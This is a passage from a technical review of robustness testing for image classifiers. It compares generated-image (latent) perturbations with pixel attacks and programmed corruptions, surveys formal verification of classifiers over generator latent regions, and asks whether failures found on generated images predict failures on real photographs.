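Faces from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, were the hardest to detect. Guo and colleagues link this to the kind of flaw each generator produces. More than half of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 faces they examined looked too perfect, which people notice at once, while StyleGAN2's typical flaws are small, such as earrings that don't match. The comparison also favours the StyleGAN models because the real photographs came from FFHQ, the collection of faces on which those models were trained. The two newest generators worked from written prompts, so their images would not necessarily match FFHQ's framing and lighting. A newer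 generator may therefore produce a better face that is less like the photographs the test is meant to extend.

Realism ratings also depend on who gives them. After a short video and practice questions about GPT-5's typical flaws, people's accuracy on single GPT-5 images rose from 82% to 94%. Ratings from untrained crowd workers are therefore not comparable with ratings from people who know what to look for.

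Both studies compared StyleGAN2 images with FFHQ photographs. People could barely tell them apart, while a trained classifier was almost never wrong. A vision system under test is also a neural network, so it may respond to traces of the generator that no human rater would notice, and a high human realism score can't rule this out. Measuring the system's accuracy on unaltered generated images, with labels that people have checked, at least shows whether such traces are enough to cause errors before any shift is applied.

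### Matching the check to the test

Weissl and colleagues ask raters about realism and label preservation separately, and record how often they are unsure. They argue that a cartoon-like picture can show a recognisable object and still be a poor test input. The same picture is valid by Riccio and Tonella's definition. The right view depends on the purpose of the test.

When a search reports individual failures, each image must be valid and have a known label, so people have to check every failure that the tester intends to report or use for retraining. A good FID for the whole set doesn't show that these images are valid, because the search selects the images that are least typical of the generator.

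An accuracy curve is still useful when some images are bad, provided that the tester knows how many there are at each shift strength. If 5% of the images at one level have changed class and the classifier correctly predicts the new class, its measured accuracy will be 5 points too low. People can estimate a 5% rate of changed labels to within about 2 percentage points by checking roughly 450 randomly chosen images at that level, rather than labeling the whole set. Image quality also has to stay about the same from level to level, or the curve will partly reflect the drop in quality. Human realism ratings can be used to check this, as can FID if a suitable set of real images exists for each level.

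In a boundary test, an ambiguous image can be a success. If people split evenly between 7 and 9, a classifier should give each label a probability of about 50%, rather than 99% to one of them. The tester therefore needs to know how human answers were distributed, which a majority vote doesn't show. Sinvad's images suit boundary tests far better than they suit tests that assume an image keeps its seed's label.

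Predicting how a vision system will behave in use requires test images that are realistic as well as valid. The generated images should be compared with real images taken under the simulated condition, and the generated set should contain that condition's variations in realistic proportions. None of the human studies described here tested these proportions, because their raters judged images one at a time or in small groups.

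## How do latent changes compare with pixel noise and hand-designed changes?

Besides realism, a tester choosing a latent change wants to know whether it finds weaknesses missed by older tests that take less effort to run. Those tests alter pixels directly, either by adding a small pattern computed to harm the vision system's performance as much as possible or by applying a programmed effect such as blur or fog.

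### Worst cases and averages

A norm-bounded attack searches for the most damaging change δ to an image's pixels, subject to a limit ε on its size. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to √(Σδᵢ²), so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right under the worst permitted change. Testers can't try every change, so they estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks and counting the images the classifier still gets right. A better attack can therefore lower a published score.

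The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. It works only partly. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the top classifier for CIFAR-100 in April 2026 correctly classified 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of images under the strongest known attack. That classifier dates from 2023, and its training set included 50 million generated images.

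Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured average performance instead of the worst case. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 programmed corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. For each type c, the corruption error is

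CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the classifier's error rate at severity s. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. On unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. On corrupted ones the average ratio was 77%, so much of the newer network's advantage had disappeared.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP on it and found that Gaussian noise clearly reduced the model's accuracy from severity 3 upwards. The paper leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically.

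### The same measure in both spaces

Buzhinsky and colleagues calculated the average distance to the nearest change that makes a classifier fail, in both pixel space and latent space. They trained five small convolutional networks for each of three tasks: reading handwritten digits, predicting gender from CelebA faces, and telling bedrooms from churches. For each task, they trained two of the networks on images with heavy pixel noise, which improves pixel robustness with less computation than adversarial training. They stopped training another after one epoch (a single pass through the training images) to keep its accuracy low.

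The table gives the results for faces and scenes. The latent searches started from the codes of real photographs. Each distance is divided by the square root of the number of values in the image or code, so that it doesn't depend on size.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | one epoch | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
| | ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
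| | augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| | noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| | noise and augmentation | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.083 |
| Scenes | one epoch | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.079 |
| | ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| | augmentation | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.104 |
| | noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |
| | noise and augmentation | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.102 |

Compared with ordinary training, noise training multiplied the pixel distance by 3.5 on faces and by 5.4 on scenes, but left the latent distance about the same or slightly smaller. For both tasks, ranking the five networks by latent distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on unaltered photographs, except that the last two swap places.

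On digits, networks that were more robust to pixel changes also tended to be more robust to latent changes. But the latent changes were so large that they moved the codes into regions the generators hadn't been trained on, so this exception is hard to interpret.

The main finding comes from ten small networks, each choosing between only two classes. Artefacts are another concern, because about half of the smallest changes to faces contained visible flaws. Buzhinsky and colleagues repeated the search after shrinking the codes further, which improved the images. The rankings still matched accuracy except for one swap in each task, so artefacts probably don't explain the result.

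### Coarse and fine changes

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues found in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) that the benefit of pixel training depends on the scale of the change. Like the Feature Perturbations program, their method changes values inside a generator (here BigGAN), but it can also change the latent code. Changing early layers alters shapes and backgrounds, while changing late layers alters edges and textures. Some internal values vary much more than others, so the method measures the change to each value in standard deviations of that value.

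For each image, the search gradually raised the limit on the size of the change until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong class. Five people voted on whether the image showed the intended class before and after the change. The table gives the average size of the change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
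|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, trained against L2 attacks | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against L∞ attacks | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made ResNet50 far more robust to changes in the generator's last six layers, raising the size of change needed to fool it from 7.4 to over 100. But it made ResNet50 less robust to changes in the first six layers, lowering that size from 89 to about 30. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers depend mainly on texture. A classifier trained to ignore small pixel patterns has to depend more on coarse features, some of which, such as the background, may also be misleading.

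The published sizes are probably not true minimums. A search over all layers can also change just the middle six, so it should never need a larger change than a search restricted to those six. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the average was 35 or 36 with all layers and 21 or 22 with the middle six. The search must often have stopped at a larger change than necessary, perhaps more often for some classifiers than for others. Still, both adversarially trained networks show a large, threefold difference in the first six layers.

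### A generator with exact codes

Most latent tests on real photographs begin with an imperfect reconstruction. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by using a normalizing flow, a generative model built entirely from reversible steps. It can turn an image into a code and then turn that code back into exactly the same image, so the code must have as many numbers as the image.

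Yüksel and colleagues compared random and optimised latent changes with a pixel attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latent changes moved images further, by an average L2 distance of 4.2 (random) and 4.6 (optimised), compared with 1.1 for the pixel attack. But the latent images were much closer to the training photographs by FID, at about 3.7 compared with 23.6 for the pixel attack. An image can therefore change a lot in pixel terms and keep ordinary-looking features. Neither L2 distance nor FID measures whether the image still belongs to its original class.

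The next table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered | Random latent change | Optimised latent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Against pixel attacks | 85% | 76.9% | 36.2% |
| With random latent changes | 96% | 94.1% | 71.2% |
| With optimised latent changes | 97% | 94.6% | 76.4% |

The classifier trained against pixel attacks lost 57% of its accuracy under the optimised latent change, while the ordinary one lost 38%. Training with latent changes reduced this drop in accuracy and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered photographs.

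*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, found that robustness to corruptions on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so results for latent changes on them may not carry over to larger images either.

### Pixel training or lower accuracy?

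Adversarial training also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images, from 76% to 58% or less in Dunn and colleagues' experiment and from 95% to 85% in Yüksel and colleagues'. If latent robustness rises and falls with ordinary accuracy, as Buzhinsky and colleagues found, this drop could explain some of the extra vulnerability.

The networks that Buzhinsky and colleagues trained for one epoch allow a rough comparison at similar accuracy. On faces, one of them was about as accurate as the network trained with noise and augmentation, and their latent distances were almost equal, at 0.080 and 0.083. On scenes, the one-epoch network had a latent distance of 0.079, while the two noise-trained networks of similar accuracy had 0.098 and 0.102. Noise training did no harm by this measure at a given accuracy, and may have helped.

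But lower accuracy can't fully explain the pattern Dunn and colleagues found. Lower accuracy should make a classifier weaker at every scale, but the adversarially trained networks were much stronger in the last six layers. EfficientNet was also nine points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet50, yet it needed only slightly larger coarse changes (97 compared with 89). A cleaner experiment would stop training an ordinary ResNet50 when it reached 58% accuracy and then repeat the coarse search.

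Pixel defences can also help with small everyday changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one such defence made a classifier's predictions much steadier as an image gradually tilted, brightened or moved, even though attackers had already found a way to bypass it.

### Do the leaders on ImageNet-C keep their lead?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, retested classifiers that had done well on ImageNet-C. They generated the test images with VQGAN, an autoencoder that builds images from a fixed list of codes. Starting from a real photograph, their program changes the code in small steps that increase the classifier's error. After each step, three pretrained models, including CLIP, vote on what the image shows. If the majority no longer recognises the original class, the program goes back one step and stops. It takes at most 50 steps.

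All the classifiers in the table are ResNet-50s with about 76% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They differ only in training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | VQGAN images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 30.6% |
| SIN (images with altered textures) | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple edits) | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| ANT (adversarial noise) | 50.4% | 30.6% |
| ANT and SIN | 52.6% | 31.1% |
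| DeepAugment (images distorted by a network) | 52.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| DAT (discrete adversarial training) | 68.0% | 52.6% |

Training on adversarial noise gained 11 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the VQGAN images. AugMix gained less on ImageNet-C, but nearly all of its gain carried over to the VQGAN images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can reward methods that merely fit them well. The noise result supports this, since noise is one of ImageNet-C's four categories of corruption. But the eight classifiers' scores on the two image sets have a rank correlation of about 0.83, so ImageNet-C predicted the order of these classifiers on the VQGAN images fairly well.

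DAT's lead may have a different cause. The method uses a VQGAN to make its training images, so it may have learned to handle this generator's images in particular. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two diffusion models, a VAE, and StyleGAN-XL, and the other classifiers ranked in broadly the same order, but the published comparison does not include DAT.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against pixel attacks kept 66% of its accuracy and an ordinary one kept 58%, the opposite of what Yüksel and colleagues found. Neither result is conclusive. The ordinary classifier's score ranged from 52% to 58% across the paper's experiments, so the eight-point gap is not much larger than that variation. The kinds of change also differ, since the VQGAN images often have shifted colours.

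The vote makes it easy to check thousands of images, but it can bias the result. When Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, the vote rejected 52% of the altered primate pictures. The classifier kept 62% of its accuracy on the primate pictures that passed, compared with 18% for dogs, probably because only easy primate pictures had passed. With the small steps of the main experiments, the figures were 27% and 18%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their images look unnatural, because the search doesn't optimize for realism.

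### Failures that carry over to other classifiers

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) compared how well latent and pixel attacks transfer between classifiers. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool one classifier, then tested the altered images on others. The latent attack alters the images' codes in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

When the attacks targeted ResNet-50, the latent images fooled nine classifiers (including ResNet-50) 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best pixel method. The gap was wider for vision transformers. On ViT-B/16, the latent attack succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative. The latent attack was also more effective against defences, including one that uses a diffusion model to clean the image.

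Shaar and colleagues attribute the advantage to the decoder, which produces smooth changes spread over large areas. Pixel attacks tend to produce fine texture that resizing or cleaning the image removes. Fine patterns also tend to depend on quirks of one particular network.

The latent changes were no harder to see than the pixel changes. Eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They accepted 91.5% of the untouched photographs as original, but only 19.0% of the latent images and between 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two pixel methods. They accepted 57.0% of the images from an attack based on a full diffusion model, but that attack transferred poorly. Eight people are too few for precise figures, but the gap between the untouched photographs and the latent images is large enough to show that changes made in latent space do not always look natural.

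The latent images may also have changed more than the pixel ones. The search penalised changes above 16/255 in any pixel value but did not forbid them. An image within this limit scores at least 24.0 on PSNR, a measure that falls as the average pixel difference grows. The latent images averaged 22.3, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255. Pixel attacks normally keep strictly to their limit, so some of the extra transfer may come from the larger changes.

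Although this study is recent, its classifiers date from 2014 to 2021, and Zhang and colleagues tested none newer than 2022. It is still an open question how far the differences between latent and pixel tests hold for today's much larger vision models.

### No common unit

There is no obvious way to match the size of a latent change to the size of a pixel change, which makes it hard to compare how much damage they do. In Yüksel and colleagues' experiment, the random latent change had a length of about 10 and the optimised one a length of at most 1, yet the optimised change moved the image slightly further in pixels. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that their noise-trained networks failed at about the same latent distance as the ordinary ones, but by then the images had changed more, both in pixel values and to the eye. Shaar and colleagues also note that a limit in latent space has no principled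 equivalent in pixels.

Some conclusions don't need a common unit. Noise training increased one distance several-fold and left the other almost unchanged, which is informative whatever the units are. A difference in how the two tests rank classifiers is also informative. A statement that latent changes "reduce accuracy by 40 points and pixel changes by 20" is not, because different limits on the size of the changes could reverse it.

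To compare two kinds of change at matched strengths, a tester could increase each until people's labeling accuracy falls to, say, 95%, and then compare the classifier's accuracy at those two settings. Collecting human labels is expensive, but it ties both scales to whether people can still recognize the image, the reason a classifier's different answer counts as an error. A cheaper option is to follow ImageNet-C and choose strengths at which a reference classifier loses the same amount of accuracy, but the result then depends on which classifier is used. For example, an ordinary ResNet50 is unusually easy to fool with changes in BigGAN's middle layers, so matching to it would set those changes at a low strength and make them look mild for other classifiers.

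Matching the strengths of the changes does not remove errors caused by the generator. In Dunn and colleagues' experiment, the judges rejected about 53 of every 192 unchanged images. Shaar and colleagues found that encoding and decoding photographs, without any attack, fooled classifiers about 10% of the time. Programmed corruptions and pixel attacks start from the photograph itself, so the accuracy losses they cause are comparable with a latent test's only if the latent test's loss is measured from the unaltered reconstruction.

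### Choosing a test

Norm-bounded attacks are a good way to test systems whose input an attacker could edit, such as a filter for uploaded images. They also rarely change the true label if the limit is small, as Riccio and Tonella found with pixel noise on MNIST. But a high score against these attacks doesn't mean a system can handle larger changes to shape or background, and based on Dunn and colleagues' results, training it to resist the attacks may make it worse at handling those changes.

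Programmed changes work better when the cause is known and simple to reproduce. A JPEG test can run the real compression algorithm, so its images are realistic and the compression level can be set exactly. Brightness changes, small rotations and camera blur are nearly as easy to program. Programming is especially useful for sensor noise, which a latent search may never produce because an autoencoder's decoder tends to smooth away fine detail. Programmed tests also give every classifier identical images, which makes scores comparable from one year to the next.

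Weather is harder to program. ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a random cloudy texture over the image, regardless of each object's distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A generator trained on photographs of fog can reproduce this effect. Generators have an even clearer advantage for changes that nobody knows how to program, such as a differently shaped car or an unfamiliar background, provided that someone checks that the labels still fit the generated images.

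For a roadside camera, a tester might therefore write code to add compression, blur and sensor noise, whose strengths the manufacturer can measure, and use a generative model to produce unfamiliar vehicles and backgrounds. Pixel attacks would be worth adding if someone could tamper with the video signal.

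## Can a model be proved robust to every change in a latent region?

Every test described so far tries a limited number of codes. If a classifier correctly labels the images from 10,000 random codes, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such codes, but it may still fail on some. A search can also miss failures that exist.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a classifier is correct for every code in a region. It treats the generator and the classifier as one network, with the code as input and the class scores as output, and calculates limits on those scores as the code varies. If the limits show that the correct class always scores highest, no code in the region can change the prediction. Otherwise, the verifier may find a code that causes an error, or run out of time.

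Researchers have mostly used verifiers to check robustness to norm-bounded pixel attacks, where a simple formula defines the permitted changes. For snow or different lighting, a generator has to supply the set of permitted changes.

### Learning the changes from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator, a conditional VAE with three networks, on pairs of a clean image x and a changed version x̃. The encoder takes both images and produces a distribution of codes that describe the change. The prior network takes only the clean image and predicts the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the codes likely to go with it. The decoder G rebuilds the changed image from the clean image and a code. Training follows that of an ordinary VAE, except that the Kullback–Leibler penalty pulls the encoder's distribution towards the prior network's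 instead of a fixed standard normal. Because the decoder already has the clean image, the code only has to describe the change, which avoids the usual blur of a VAE.

The learned perturbation set contains every image the decoder can make from codes within a radius δ:

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) : ‖u‖ ≤ δ}.

The centre of the ball, u = 0, gives the changed image at the middle of the learned distribution, which is generally not the clean image. A small ball therefore covers changes close to that one, and may leave out both the mildest and the strongest changes.

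Wong and Kolter want such a set to have two properties. The necessary subset property requires S(x) to contain an image within a stated distance of the real x̃. Without it, worst-case tests would miss real changes. The sufficient likelihood property requires x̃ to have at least a stated probability when u is drawn at random from the ball, which makes random draws useful as training data.

Their first theorem links the necessary subset property to the training loss. Suppose that, for a given pair, the decoder's squared error averages at most E over the encoder's codes. Let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then some u with

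‖u‖ ≤ B·r + √(ΣKᵢ)

gives an image whose squared error is at most E/(1 − α). Kᵢ limits how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior network's in the i-th number of the code, and B approaches 1 as these departures shrink. The main step is short. If every code in a region holding half the probability had an error above 2E, the average would exceed E, so at least one code in that region must do better. The other terms convert a distance from the encoder's mean into a distance from the prior network's.

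The second theorem bounds the average error over random draws from the ball, which gives the likelihood property. But the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. At divergences like the 69.3 that Wong and Kolter measured on CIFAR-10, this factor is far too large for the bound to be useful.

Both theorems assume a low loss, so they guarantee nothing for a new pair with a high loss. They also don't limit what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter show why with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. A spike 100 high and 0.0002 wide adds less than 0.01 to the average. Similarly, a generator could produce good images on average but a very bad one at some point in the ball. A verifier has to include that point, even though random tests would almost never reach it.

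### Why the generator's last layer causes trouble

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Haoze Wu, Tagomori and colleagues verify classifiers against sets of this kind. (This is not the Wu of the StyleSpace paper.) For an image x with label y, they check whether the classifier assigns y to every image in S(x).

Most verifiers are built for ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. A verifier can treat these two cases separately without losing precision. But many generators end in a sigmoid, ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which maps each pixel value to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid isn't made of straight pieces, so verifiers bound it with one straight line above and another below.

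Suppose the input to one pixel's sigmoid can lie between 0 and 4. The best straight-line lower bound on the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.98 over that range. At an input of 2, the bound is 0.74 but the true pixel value is 0.88, so the verifier must allow for a value that the generator can't produce at that input. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so these loose bounds admit many images that the generator never makes. A classifier failure on one of those images is a false counterexample.

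Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a false counterexample makes it necessary. They start with the straight lines and run a verifier called Marabou. If it proves the property, the result also holds for the real network, because the loose bounds include everything the generator can do. If it returns a counterexample, the program checks whether the values at each sigmoid match the curve. If they all match, the counterexample is real. Where they don't, the program adds a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve. In the example, one segment would run from the curve at 0 to the curve at 2 and the other from there to the curve at 4, which rules out the value of 0.74. The program adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round.

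To measure the benefit of refinement, they raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could not reach an answer within 20 minutes. For shear, which slants a digit sideways, the smallest pair of networks had an average proved radius of 0.104 with straight-line bounds alone, 0.139 when Marabou also split the ReLU cases, and 0.157 with the new refinement. Across all ten pairs of networks, refinement increased the radius proved with splitting by between 5% and 13%. The gain in radius is modest, but these codes have eight numbers, so a radius 13% larger gives about 2.6 times the volume.

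### What they could prove

The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images could be certified for each shift. Each shift has its own generator, and the classifiers had ordinary training.

| Dataset | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| | contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
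| | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| | contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The verifier may have run out of time on some of the images missing from these counts, so the classifier does not necessarily fail on all of them. The drop from 76 to 4 for shear may therefore reflect the verifier's limits as well as the classifier's. The rows are also hard to compare because δ = 0.2 means a different amount of change for each generator.

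It is unclear how much of each shift these balls cover. If δ limits each of the eight numbers separately, which is the more generous reading, only about one in 2,200 random draws from the prior falls within δ = 0.5. If just one of the numbers affects the image, 38% of draws fall within the limit on that number. Counting how many real changed images have codes inside the ball would measure the coverage directly.

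Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier, using shear and 500 correctly classified images for each.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, generated shear | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM (seeks features that work across several environments) | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
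| Against pixel attacks | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA (uses a learned model of the shift) | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA did best on every measure involving shear, so it helps to know in advance which shift to expect. IRM and training against pixel attacks gave almost the same accuracy on sheared digits but very different certified rates at δ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not a reliable substitute for verification. Their result shows that the two can differ, but part of the gap could be because some networks are easier to verify than others.

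### How large a problem can verifiers handle?

The classifiers in these experiments are tiny. One of the two used for CIFAR-10 has roughly 4,000 weights, while a ResNet50 has about 25 million. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle popular architectures like ResNet50.

Their shear problem later became a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems using equally priced hardware. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the combined generator and classifier has 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. It takes 792 inputs, 784 for the digit's pixels, which stay fixed in each problem, and 8 for the code. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA, each settled 71 of the 72 problems, proving 63 and finding counterexamples to 8.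 The rules allowed an average of at most five minutes per problem.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Another benchmark in the same competition joined an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the picture. The combined networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which varied within small ranges, and two tools settled all 21 problems. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, where all 3,072 pixel values could vary by 1/255, the best tool settled only 42% of problems, although the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easiest ones. A latent region with few dimensions can therefore be much easier to verify than a pixel region. This advantage would largely disappear for a diffusion model whose latent code has as many values as the image, and the verifier would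 also have to track the region through many denoising steps.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that had grown from 20 benchmarks to 25. CORA's team still listed the shear problem among its entries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had a new way of discarding parts of the region that it had already proved safe. Another tool, NNV, added a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

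A proof also depends on the verifier working correctly. After the 2024 competition, Marabou's developers acknowledged that their entry could wrongly report some transformer problems as proved, and traced the fault to an external optimiser. Three separate tools reached the same totals on the shear benchmark, which is reassuring.

### Certificates from random samples

Wong and Kolter used a probabilistic method, randomised smoothing, which works with networks of any size because it only needs to run them. It adds normal noise to the code many times, decodes each noisy code, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s and at least a share p of the noisy codes give that answer, the vote can't change within a radius of

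s·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With s = 3.19 and p = 99%, the radius is about 7.4. Wong and Kolter used 10,000 samples per image to estimate p, which left a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The certificate applies to the vote, so the deployed system would have to vote too.

They learned a perturbation set from 12 of the programmed corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, at the highest severity. Half of the corrupted test images had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. With s = 3.19, they certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. They trained another classifier on the worst codes a search could find, and a similar search then found no failures on 66.1% of images at radius 3.9 and 55.6% at 10.2. The classifiers differ, but such a gap is typical because a search can miss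 failures and a certificate can understate robustness.

The radius also determines which corruptions the certificate covers. A ball of radius 5 includes defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but not fog, frost or snow. Reporting only that a classifier was "certified against common corruptions" would therefore greatly overstate the result.

### Checking the learned set against real pairs

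These guarantees cover only the images that one generator can make from one starting image, using codes in one ball. A real foggy photograph is outside the guarantee unless the generator can reproduce it. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest examining both the learned shifts and the counterexamples. A counterexample may reveal a fault in the classifier, or it may be a bad image that shows where the generator needs more training.

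A tester can also check the set on pairs held out from training, by searching the ball for the image closest to each real changed image. Wong and Kolter did this with CIFAR-10 corruptions and with a collection of 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The mean squared error per pixel value was 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for 30 scenes held out from training. This is good evidence that the changes the generator learned carry over to new images.

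A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a proof about generated images extends to the real ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 means that a typical value is off by about 0.07. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, that is an L2 distance of about 3.9, whereas the pixel attack in Yüksel and colleagues' experiment moved images by only 1.1. An ordinary reconstruction error is much less harmful than an attack of the same size, but the proof doesn't cover the difference between a real image and its reconstruction. A verifier could allow for this difference by adding a margin of pixel changes around every generated image, but the proof would then be much harder to find.

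The check also has to use the same radius as the proof. Wong and Kolter measured the errors within a ball large enough to include the codes of all their validation pairs, which meant a radius of 28 for the corruptions. They certified robustness only at much smaller radii. Wu and colleagues do not report how many real changed images have a close match within the balls they verified. Their shifts were all programmed, so the pairs could show only whether the generator had learned the program. Checking real fog or snow would require photographs of the same scene with and without it, which Wu and colleagues expect to be costly.

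If a tester did this for 300 randomly chosen pairs and found a close match inside the proved ball every time, they could be 95% confident that at least 99% of pairs from the same source have such a match. The proof's guarantee for real images would therefore rest on a sample, and it would not extend to other cameras or places. The tester could also run the classifier directly on the 300 changed photographs to estimate its accuracy without a generator. The proof would add coverage of changes that nobody photographed, such as lighting angles between the 25 in the collection, provided that the generator renders them correctly.

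## Do failures on generated images predict failures on real ones?

A classifier that misclassifies a generated picture of a dog in snow may not misclassify a photograph of one. Testers make three separate claims about real images: that a particular failure will recur in a photograph of the same scene, that accuracy will fall by about the same amount under the same shift, and that competing models will rank in the same order.

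Tests on generated images might predict a classifier's error rate on real images, its specific failures, or its ranking against other classifiers, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of generated snow scenes, all of them showing dogs, and 10% of real snow scenes, all of them showing cars. The error rates match, but the classifier fails on different objects. Rankings can also match when every accuracy figure from generated images is 20 points too high.

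### Photographing a failure

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate photos of plates in the grass. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified only 2% of them correctly. This may be at least partly due to missing food rather than the grass, because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly all empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass.

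To separate the two causes, they used textual inversion, which leaves the diffusion model unchanged and learns a new "word" for its prompts from example images. Here, the examples were ImageNet's training photographs of one class. With the new word for "plate", the diffusion model generated plates much more like ImageNet's. The classifier got 90% of these right in ordinary settings and 75% on grass. When they prompted for empty plates, accuracy dropped to 6%.

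Vendrow and colleagues then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs to confirm that emptiness was the main problem. This is the most direct check available. A few photographs are enough to identify a cause this strong, but not to show whether grass also lowers accuracy by 15 points in real photographs. Some scenes, such as those with polar bears, are also much harder to stage.

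### Measuring the loss from the right starting point

Generated images can change a classifier's accuracy before anyone adds a shift. *CNS-Bench* tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on generated images from 100 randomly chosen classes. The network's accuracy was 0.68 on plain Stable Diffusion images and 0.74 after textual inversion had matched them more closely to ImageNet. FID, the distance between the statistics of the generated images and those of ImageNet, fell from 33.8 to 27.1. A ResNet-50 scores about 0.80 on ImageNet's validation photographs, though that figure covers all 1,000 classes.

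Suppose classifiers A and B both get 80% of real photographs right and 64% of generated snow scenes right, a drop of 16 points each. On generated images without snow, A gets 74% right and B gets 68%. Adding snow therefore lowers A's accuracy by 10 points and B's by only 4. The rest of each drop comes from the switch to generated images, and a tester who ignored that switch would call the two classifiers equally sensitive to snow.

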